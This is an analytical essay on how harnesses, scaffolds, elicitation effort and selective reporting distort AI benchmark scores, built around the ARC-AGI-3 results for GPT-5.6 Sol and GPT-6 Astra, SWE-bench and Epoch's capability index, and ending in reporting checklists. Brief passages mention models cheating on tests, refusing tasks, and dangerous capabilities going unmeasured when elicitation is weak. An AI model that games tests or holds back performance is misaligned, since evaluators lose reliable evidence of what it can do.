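OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games through its Responses API, with reasoning retained and compaction instead of the cut-off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it thought less before each action. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. People often say that humans solve 100% of the games, but this means only that some people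 finished every game.

OpenAI had clear reasons to want this result. A competitor had just roughly quadrupled its score, and the post recommends an API that OpenAI sells. OpenAI chose the two settings, ran the test itself and published only their combined effect. It tested no other developer's model, so the post does not show whether Claude or Gemini would gain as much from similar features.

The explanation is still plausible without OpenAI's word for it. A model that loses its plans after each action will probably waste actions, and the scoring formula penalises that heavily. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but approved general API settings open to all users. He conceded that different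 settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

The scores don't support the claim in The Decoder's headline, though. Sol's 38.3% comes from the 25 public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the 55 semi-private ones, so comparing them cannot show which model is better. For the same reason, the effect of the settings on Sol is the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, not the larger rise from 7.8%.

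### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, both of which OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results and the cost of each run.

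| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

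Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so higher spending does not explain the higher scores. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, including public games, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Raising reasoning effort from low to max increased the Standard score by 45 points and the adapter score by less than one. Part of the reason is that an adapter score of 98% leaves almost no room to improve. The differences between the adapter scores are too small to interpret, because ARC Prize ran each setting once and a single game is worth 1.8 points.

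Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, Astra does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. Testing this guess would require repeated runs and reading the replies.

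Astra's notes help explain why it did much better than Sol in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found them unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, and in one game it recorded which coordinates to click to turn, lengthen or shorten each moving part. In the Standard harness a model depends on its notes to remember its conclusions, so the score measures both note-taking and the ability to work out a game. The adapter makes careful notes less necessary.

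ARC Prize argues for reporting both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future general intelligence to solve the games. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize said it would publish both scores from then on, with labels.

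Publishing both scores is a sensible way to avoid choosing between equal conditions and best performance. But the Standard harness probably handicaps a model more if its developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning, and a lead with the adapter may come from the developer's memory features.

The adapter also fits the March rule better than it first appears to, because retained reasoning and compaction had become features of a general-purpose API, the kind through which the paper set out to test models. The paper had also predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would end up behind the developers' APIs.

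### From 7.8% to 99.9%

The scores that spread after the launch were 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site The Next Web (TNW), points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch report printed the two scores together without mentioning this, and that another of its articles, on the same basis, described the model as level with humans.

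The figures for the two models and two harnesses, all on the semi-private games, are:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total rise is 99.9 − 7.8 = 92.1 points. It can be split by changing the model first and then the harness:

- from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points
- from the Standard harness to the adapter with Astra: 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points

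On this calculation, about 60% of the rise came from the new model and 40% from the new harness. The like-for-like gain is still 54.9 points, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 55 games and one run each.

The split depends on the order of the two changes. Suppose Sol would score x with the adapter. Changing the harness first and then the model gives x − 7.8 points for the harness and 99.9 − x for the model. The two orders agree only if

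99.9 − x = 54.9, or x = 45.0.

Under the second order, the model's share of the gain is more than 54.9 points if Sol would score below 45% with the adapter, and less if Sol would score above 45%. Neither order is the correct one, and their results differ by the interaction between model and harness.

It is tempting to fill the empty cell with OpenAI's result for Sol on the public games. But there are several ways to do so, and they disagree:

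| Method | Estimate of x | Credit to the model if the harness changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Use Sol's public score of 38.3% as it stands | 38.3% | 61.6 points |
| Add the public gain of 25.0 points to 7.8% | 32.8% | 67.1 points |
| Multiply 7.8% by the public ratio of 2.88 | 22.5% | 77.4 points |

None of these methods is sound, because the semi-private games are different games, and a feature that saves many actions in one game may save none in another. OpenAI also used its own implementation of the two settings, while ARC Prize used the adapter. All three estimates fall below 45%, so the first order may understate the new model's contribution, but the only way to find out is to run Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games.

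The 37.2-point difference also reflects a change in effort setting, because Astra's best Standard score came at max effort and its best adapter score at high effort. The difference is 35.9 points with max effort in both harnesses and 45.1 with high effort in both.

TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave a top score of 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at max effort, and that the published post gave 99.99%.

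### Did the Standard harness stay the same?

The 54.9 points are a like-for-like gain only if Sol in July and Astra in September ran in the same scaffold. ARC Prize's descriptions suggest that they did, at least roughly. The April prompt carried the model's replies forward. In July, OpenAI described a scaffold that kept moves and brief notes, and in September, ARC Prize described one that keeps the notes a model chooses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page named no harness in June, but by September it included short descriptions of both harnesses. "Standard harness" is therefore probably a new name for the existing software.

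These descriptions would not reveal a smaller change, such as raising the history limit above 175,000 characters. A longer history would have helped Astra, and the scaffold would then account for part of the 54.9 points. ARC Prize's testing code is public, so comparing the July and September versions could show whether there was such a change. Rerunning Sol on the September version would be better still, since the result would also reflect changes outside the code.

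The spending limit could have changed the comparison too. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, and together they cost about $358,500 at the listed prices. Both the June and September versions of the leaderboard page state that they show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

The limit is probably left over from the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which were cheaper to run. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper puts the cost of a full evaluation at tens of thousands of dollars, so the limit never suited this benchmark. But ARC Prize has since revised the policy to describe the two harnesses and left the limit in place. Another possible explanation is that ARC Prize counts only its own spending towards the limit, not donated API credits. However, the policy contains no such rule, and it bases published costs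 on retail prices regardless of who pays.

If ARC Prize enforced the limit for Sol but not for Astra, Sol's 7.8% could be too low, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong. According to TNW, Astra's price per token is two and a half times Sol's. At Sol's prices, the tokens in Astra's Standard runs would have cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, so Sol could have reached a $10,000 limit before finishing. But Sol probably used fewer tokens than Astra, because it would have been stuck on early levels in most games, and ARC Prize ends a level once the model has taken five times as many actions as the median human. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing the cost of Sol's run and stating whether it finished.

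### Which set of games is harder?

In the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This fits the paper's description of the public games as intentionally easier for both humans and AI. The testing policy contradicts the paper, describing the public set as harder and predicting that models will score higher on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize may have changed its mind after seeing more results, or one of the two statements may be a mistake. Sol's scores do not settle the question. Each public game is worth four points, so a gap of 5.5 points is about one and a half games, and a single run on 25 games can easily be off by that much. Sol may also have had an advantage on the public games because they were online before its release and could have entered its training data. Until ARC Prize reconciles the statements, there is no sound basis for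 using the difficulty of one set to adjust scores from the other.

The same mismatch between sets affects a claim in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, says its scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands doesn't name the task set but says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games". The public set has 25 games and the semi-private set has 55, so Strands almost certainly used the public one. The 30.16% baseline comes from the semi-private set, so the 70-point gain is the difference between scores on different games.

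Strands describes its scaffold as the same one developers use in their products. The general tools may be the same, but the code in the post also contains instructions in the benchmark's action format and uses parts of PRO-LONG, a scaffold that ARC Prize had already tried on these games. Chollet's distinction would probably exclude the scaffold from the official leaderboard. By 19 July, outsiders had already reported near-perfect public scores of 99.0% and 99.9% on the community leaderboard, at costs of $400 and $654.

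NVIDIA similarly says that its AVO agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. This figure is also self-reported, and it is comparable with the official 30.2% only if NVIDIA ran AVO on the semi-private games. Still, the Strands and NVIDIA results suggest that Opus 5 can solve many more of these games with code and a searchable history than the official score implies.

### Scores since September

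Several later models have scores close to Astra's. ARC Prize's *Results* page listed these, among others, in November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |

The page lists one score per model without naming the harness, so its entries can't be used to extend the two-by-two comparison to other models. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is consistent with Astra's best adapter run, and still lists GPT-5.6 at its July score of 7.78%. The benchmark owner's summary therefore shows in one column the two scores that TNW regretted combining.

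The missing harness label matters most for scores in the middle. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% would beat Astra's best Standard result if it came from the Standard harness, but would be well below Astra's worst adapter result if it came from an adapter. The scores of 96% and above are probably adapter results. If so, the adapter version of the test can no longer separate the leading models. Astra's best Standard score was 37 points below 100%, so Standard scores for the newer models would better show whether they are still improving.

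## How these choices mislead researchers, decision makers and the public

People rarely use a benchmark score on its own. Forecasters fit lines through series of scores, researchers cite them in claims about AI in general, companies and governments compare them with thresholds, and journalists print the newest score beside the previous one. If the setup changed between two scores and nobody reports it, the difference looks like a change in the models.

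### How a change of setup bends a trend

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model every quarter for two years. The first model scores 40%, and each later model is really three points better than the one before. After the fourth model the evaluator improves the scaffold, which adds six points to every later score. The published series is

40, 43, 46, 49, 58, 61, 64, 67.

The fifth model seems to be a breakthrough because it gains nine points instead of three. A straight line fitted through all eight scores rises by 4.1 points a quarter, over a third faster than the models improved. That line reaches 90% after another 5.3 quarters, while the models would need 7.7. The forecast is about seven months too early, although every score is correct for its setup.

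A setup that lowers scores has the opposite effect, and if several things change at once, the direction of the effect may be unclear. According to the website AI Productivity, the February 2026 update of SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark that keeps replacing its tasks with recent ones, removed an 80-step limit and the demonstrations in the prompt. Removing the limit probably raised scores, removing the demonstrations may have lowered them, and the tasks were also new.

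Epoch AI revised its SWE-bench Verified runs in the same month, causing a similar break, but the changelog on its SWE-bench page does not give the size of the improvement. A blog post about the revision, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists new scores of 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1. Epoch's scores show a six-point gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but comparing OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 with Epoch's figure for GPT-5.2 would show a fall of 2.3 points. The post attributes the whole gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores to the scaffold, although the prompt, token limits and choice of tasks may also have differed.

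Epoch's retests of older models remove the false jump, but they leave fewer models in the series, so its slope is less certain.

Developers also change how they test models within their own series of scores. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) compiles Anthropic's published SWE-bench Verified scores and notes that Anthropic stopped using a custom scaffold starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 63.7%. If the custom scaffold had helped the earlier models, the published series understates how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on them.

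### An index built from the highest scores

Models eventually reach the top of any one benchmark, so tracking progress over a long period requires combining several. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 59 benchmarks to put models on a single scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at every index value. Some of the scores come from Epoch's own runs and some from other leaderboards. Others come from developers, mostly on older benchmarks such as MMLU.

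When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different effort levels or on different hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This protects the index against many of the faults that hosts cause, because a bad run doesn't affect the index if there is also a good one.

Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch used to score each configuration of a model separately and later switched to using each model's best result. For example, the scale in Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gave 150 points to "GPT-5 (medium)", which is GPT-5 at one effort level. Index values copied before and after the switch may therefore not be comparable.

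Taking the highest score probably makes the trend a little too steep. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the error grows with the number of scores. Suppose a model does equally well in every setting, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the higher of two scores will be 1.1 points too high, and the highest of six will be 2.5 points too high. Newer models can have more scores to choose from, since GPT-4 had no effort levels and GPT-6 Astra has six. Averaging over many benchmarks does not remove this bias, because it raises scores on all of them. Epoch AI also tends to test frontier models first, so smaller models have fewer scores to choose from.

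Better scaffolds could have a larger effect. Few people rerun a 2023 model in a 2026 scaffold, so the older model keeps its original best score while new models benefit from what evaluators have learned since. This also makes the trend too steep.

The newest models have few scores at release, and the services hosting them may still have bugs, so their index values may rise as more results arrive. Progress can therefore appear to slow at the end of the curve, only for the slowdown to disappear later. The index includes the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks but not the third, so Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 does not affect it.

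### Research on models that are no longer the best

Academic studies have another problem, which is that the model is often out of date by the time anyone reads the result. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that test named language models on applied work such as medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper they calculated

gap = ECI of the best model available at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper.

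The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so this gap corresponds to eight or nine months of progress. Starace cites a gap of 10.85 points from 4,766 papers, apparently from an earlier version of the audit.

This figure depends heavily on a guess about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text say when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other assumptions:

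| Assumed date of the test | Median gap in ECI points | Equivalent in progress since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 12 to 13 months |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8 to 9 months |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | About 3 months |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 | About 3 months |

The papers that state test dates suggest that many researchers choose a fairly recent model, and that most of the delay comes between testing and publication. But these papers are not a random sample. Medical papers state a date far more often than coding papers, and researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully. The row for the day of publication is the most useful to a reader because it hardly depends on when the tests took place. On the day a typical paper appears, its best model is about a year behind the frontier. The gap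 is also widening, by about four index points a year under the 180-day assumption.

The gap measures only which model a paper tested. Because a model's index value comes from its best scores in any setting, a paper that tested GPT-5 with little reasoning counts as if it had tested GPT-5 at its best-scoring settings. Readers usually can't correct for this. Of 524 papers on models capable of reasoning, 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, report every setting that applied to the model they tested.

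To illustrate how much settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, which together reduce it to 9.9%. This is weak evidence about the effect of setup, because the three downgrades based on direct measurements on that benchmark also switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general, and the practice is becoming more common. If a model can do something, stronger models usually can too, but a finding that it can't may already be out of date. Old models and weak setups therefore mostly lead readers to underestimate current AI. The audit found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far their models were behind the frontier, so it gives no reason to think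 that critics of AI pick weaker models on purpose.

### Forecasts from weak and strong setups

Forecasters have to decide how much elicitation to assume. In a 2025 forecast of AI agents' abilities, Pimpale and colleagues distinguished low from high elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

The Claude scores that Keenable compiled rose from about 20% to about 80% in fifteen months, or four points a month. At that pace, the 29-point difference means that a forecast based on low elicitation would predict any given score about seven months later than one based on high elicitation. Both forecasts could still have the right slope if the difference stays the same for later models. If newer models depend less on elicitation, scores under low elicitation start lower and rise faster than those under high elicitation.

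Mixing the two is worse, because a forecaster who starts with the 33% score and adds later scores from well-tuned scaffolds will mistake up to 29 points of improvement from better elicitation for growth in capability.

METR's time horizons, which many forecasts rely on, also come from uneven elicitation. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and it treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Lower bounds give the right growth rate only if they are all about equally far below the true values. The trend is too steep if the two tuned models come late in the series and too flat if they come early.

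### Missing a dangerous capability

Safety decisions often depend on a threshold. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. If elicitation matters as much on those tasks as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, the model would score 33% on a quick test and 62% on a thorough one. A company that ran only the quick test would release the model without the safeguards it had promised.

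The company could allow for weak elicitation with a safety margin. To cover a gap of 29 points, it would have to act at a measured score of 21%. A margin that wide would also restrict many models that can't do the tasks, so spending more on elicitation and keeping a smaller margin is usually better.

In 2024, METR published guidelines on how much elicitation is enough, based on the reasons why a model fails:

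- Spurious failures have nothing to do with ability and are easy to fix. The scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused the task. The evaluator should fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce them on a separate set of practice tasks and accept those that remain in the final test.
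- Some failures are trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on them with the practice tasks only.

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on such a test, whereas it usually benefits from a high one. METR therefore says that evaluators must not exclude or rerun tasks in a way that lowers the total score. It also suggests that another team should try to get a higher score. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

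The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their risk evaluations. Their tests should match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model, as well as the scaffolds and tools the model will have in normal use. This is a sensible minimum, but companies must still judge how skilled the misuser would be.

### Buying a product that looks better than it is

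For a buyer, the usual danger is a score that is too high. A company that reads OpenAI's 76.3% for GPT-5.1 but runs the model in software more like Epoch's scaffold should expect something nearer 68%. Failures would rise from 24 to 32 per hundred tasks, and the company would need a third more staff time to deal with them.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than most buyers have. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed five models' solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected many that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing by using their judgements of the original human fixes as a baseline. Tuning a scaffold until more solutions pass may not make the code any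 more acceptable to a maintainer. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among others, which is good advice for buyers too.

### What developers choose to show

Most people learn about a new model from its developer's announcement or from news reports based on it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they counted, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

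A benchmark that a developer uses only once cannot show a trend. Readers can compare models if the developer prints rivals' scores next to its own, but the developer has usually either chosen the setup for those scores or copied them from another source.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally good, and the measured difference on each of 20 benchmarks has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer reports only the five best results, they will show an average gain of about 2.4 points. Baack and colleagues did not have access to unpublished results, so they can't tell how often this happens. Developers can also have innocent reasons for changing benchmarks, such as when models have reached the top of the old ones or a new model is meant for different work.

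Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it as a coding benchmark, while others described it as a test of reasoning or of agents. Baack and colleagues left technical documents such as model cards out of their analysis. Some developers explain their setups in more detail there, but few members of the public read those documents.

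In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, but outsiders could not test o3 until OpenAI released it in April 2025. Epoch AI then measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, or tested on a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different version from the one announced in December. Both scores may well have been accurate for what each organisation tested, but for four months the public had only the higher one.

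Press reports can also make the opposite mistake. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion article by an AI engineer, lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 among its "genuinely striking" results without mentioning a harness, so a reader who stops there will think that Astra nearly solved the benchmark under any conditions. Further down, the article gives both of Astra's scores and names the harnesses, but it describes the 62.7% from the Standard harness as "essentially tied with its predecessor", when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. It concludes from the difference between Astra's two scores that a "huge share" of reported model improvement comes from harnesses. A reader who gets this far will think that the model itself hardly improved.

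### How much progress remains in a fixed setup

The strongest objection to these concerns is that AI has improved greatly even where the setup stayed the same. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but have still driven progress, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). On this view, setup choices distort how much AI appears to have improved, and when, more than they cast doubt on whether it improved. The evidence mostly supports this view, but only for large gains.

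On ARC-AGI-3, Astra beat Sol by almost 55 points, probably in the same harness. SWE-bench Verified scores also rose a lot under one evaluator, Vals AI. In August 2025, Vals AI tested 13 models in a standard framework, and GPT-5 came first with 68.8%. About thirteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's archived SWE-bench results, which is 28 points higher.

Vals may have changed its scaffold during that time. In 2025 it gave the models "a suite of agentic tools", but the 2026 results come from mini-SWE-agent, which is much simpler. Epoch AI puts the largest scaffold effect for GPT-5 at 11 points, and subtracting that still leaves a gain of 17 points.

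Even with a fixed setup, some of the remaining 17 points could come from memorization, given the training exposure that OpenAI found, and no choice of scaffold would reveal that. The ARC-AGI-3 gain is better evidence because it comes from the semi-private games.

Testing every model in the same scaffold can also exaggerate progress. In the CAIS runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the Codex scaffold's advantage over Terminus-2 shrank from 25 points for GPT-5 to about 4 for GPT-5.4, so the improvement between the two models is about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex. A model that needs less help from its scaffold has improved in a useful way, but a company that already used Codex would have noticed much less of that improvement.

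When two models are close, the setup can determine which one scores higher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's tests. Keenable lists Opus 4.6 at 81.4% with a modified prompt, a gain of half a point. Gringras and Salahshoor give 80.8% for Opus 4.6, which is apparently Anthropic's result with the ordinary prompt and is a tenth of a point below Opus 4.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 leads by 1.8 points in Anthropic's figures and by 5.3 in CAIS's runs with Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 is probably the better coding model, but a reader who saw only the SWE-bench Verified scores could have concluded that progress had stopped.

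## Reporting a score and checking someone else's

The 0.1-point difference between the scores of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would mislead few readers if evaluators reported the margin of error and the setup with each score. Evaluators need most of this information to run the test anyway, so publishing it takes little extra work.

### What to publish

1. Before the first run, write down which question the score will answer: which model does better under equal conditions, how well one model can do with the best setup, or how well a finished product works. NAAIMES also treats preregistration as best practice. The evaluator gets its experiments and a draft report approved before it starts work with the model.
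2. Pin every version. NAAIMES asks for the model version, the host, the prompt templates, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code.
3. Try a few tasks first, read the logs, and compare the result with a known score.
4. Run every task several times. The researchers behind Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) use five runs per task. An agent that scores 70% may fail the same 30% of tasks every time, or different tasks each time. A user can plan around the first kind of failure but not the second, and a single run can't tell them apart.
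5. Give the standard error, the cost, and the number of errors, cut-off replies and detected cheating attempts, with the rule for scoring each.
6. Say how many setups were tried. A full description of the winning prompt does not reveal that the evaluator picked it from six.
7. Release the logs for public tasks. For private tasks, publish the result of each one under a number that gives away nothing about the question.

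Here is what a complete entry could look like. The model, the companies, the benchmark and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Example entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Heron 2 fix more Python bugs than Heron 1 in the same plain scaffold? |
| Tasks | PatchYard 2.1, all 400 tasks |
| Model | heron-2-2026-10-14, reasoning effort "high" |
| Prompt and sampling | Prompt file v3, no system prompt, temperature 1.0, at most 64,000 tokens per reply |
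| Scaffold | PlainLoop 1.4, command line only, full history kept, no compaction |
| Environment | Published container images, 8 GB of memory reserved and 24 GB allowed, no internet |
| Limits | 150 steps or 60 minutes per task; 18 of 1,200 attempts reached one of them |
| Scoring | Hidden tests v2.1; cheating counts as failure (6 attempts) |
| Access | Developer's own API, no aggregator, earlier reasoning sent back, 20–22 October 2026 |
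| Setups tried | One, chosen before the test |
| Result | 61.5%, the mean of three runs (61.0, 62.5, 61.0); standard error 2.2 points |
| Earlier model | Heron 1, rerun in the same week and setup: 55.0%; gain 6.5 points, standard error 1.9 |
| Errors | 26 attempts rerun after host errors; 4 still failed and count as wrong |
| Cost | $1,140 at list prices, or $0.95 per attempt |
| Logs and code | Commit hash, results for every task, full logs for the 40 public tasks |
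| Interests | The developer donated $500 of API credit and could not change the report |

The rerun of the older model is the most useful line for judging progress. It roughly doubles the cost, but without it a reader has to find an old score and assume that only the model has changed.

### One locked scaffold or a grid

The invented entry compares two models in one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues call this a locked design and consider it one of two valid ways to rank models. The other is a grid, in which the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold.

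The smallest valid grid has two models and two scaffolds. The evaluator keeps the tasks and their order, the environment, the scoring script, the API settings and the stopping rules the same throughout. The scaffolds must differ in something likely to affect the work, such as how they shorten the history or report a failed command. The evaluator then publishes all the scores, how much they vary between models and between scaffolds, and the number of times two models swap ranks between scaffolds.

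For either design, Zhang and colleagues want a "Harness Card" with seven groups of items. The right-hand column shows what they disclosed for the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

| Group | What to disclose | Their own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its isolation, file and network access, time and step limits, the script that starts the evaluation | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
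| Tools | The list of tools, their format and selection, error messages, which errors lead to a retry, whether the model can see each tool | Relevant tools only, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, old steps summarised, five earlier steps retrieved |
| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, retries, escalation, delegation, return to earlier states | Three attempts, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
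| Observability | What the scaffold logs and in what format, and whether others can audit failures | Full logs, ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Answer parser, format checks, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies, check of the final patch | Self-check at each step, full validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, banned actions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | Tools from an approved list |

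The card describes the scaffold well but has no place for the host, the endpoint, the reasoning effort, omitted tasks or the number of runs. Zhang and colleagues give some of these details separately. They called each model through its developer's API with default settings and a limit of 4,096 output tokens. That limit could cut off a reasoning model before it finishes reasoning, and readers can notice this possible problem only because Zhang and colleagues published the limit.

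They also published both runs of their grid separately. In all nine combinations of model and scaffold, the two runs differ by at most one task in a hundred, which is very close for agents. If each model had an even chance of solving each of just ten tasks, and always solved or always failed the rest, all nine pairs would be this close about once in 500 experiments. The models may have been unusually consistent, which readers could check with task-by-task logs.

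A grid costs

models × scaffolds × tasks × runs × price per attempt.

The three-by-three grid on 100 tasks cost $215.79. The accounting leaves open whether this covers one run or both, so an attempt cost either $0.24 or $0.12. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two runs each, the designs would cost:

| Design | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, three models | 3,000 | $360 to $720 |
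| Grid, two models and two scaffolds | 4,000 | $480 to $960 |
| Grid, three models and three scaffolds | 9,000 | $1,080 to $2,160 |

These sums are small for a company, but other benchmarks cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's official ARC-AGI-3 runs averaged about $30,000 each, so nine would cost about $270,000.

An evaluator can save money by using fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of all nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at over $47,000. They estimate that 14 tasks from each would rank models almost as reliably for $8,144. The savings could pay for more scaffolds. With very many tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking approaches

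model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / k).

For the pair of models from Ramp's test, using four scaffolds instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.27 to about 0.60.

The main objection to a locked scaffold is that its maker's assumptions affect the ranking. For example, a scaffold that keeps the whole history favours models that handle long contexts well. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection and add that a locked scaffold hides the gains that better scaffolds could bring. A grid only reduces the problem, because somebody still chooses the scaffolds, and two that are nearly identical will make the ranking look more stable than it is. A reasonable compromise is to lock one scaffold for the whole leaderboard and retest the top few models in a second scaffold when their scores are close.

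### What evaluators already do

Epoch AI publishes its task code and settings and reports a standard error with each of its own results. Readers can use the Inspect framework's log viewer to see every exchange with the model, how the code scored each answer and how many tokens the model used. A reader who doubts a score can therefore look for misread answers without paying for a new run.

Copyright discussions have kept the logs for one mathematics benchmark offline, and the viewer covers only ten public questions from FrontierMath. The published code is "extremely close" to what Epoch ran, and Epoch says it will link each run to an exact version. Until then, a reader can't rule out small differences between the published code and the code used for a given run.

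ARC Prize has stronger rules on conflicts of interest. It names all its donors, which include AI companies. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its policy, though not each result. It publishes its code and, for ARC-AGI-3, a replay of each game. It promises results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model is already public.

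Its statistics are weaker because it runs each configuration only once. In November 2026, its results page also lacked the harness labels promised in the policy.

### Official guidance

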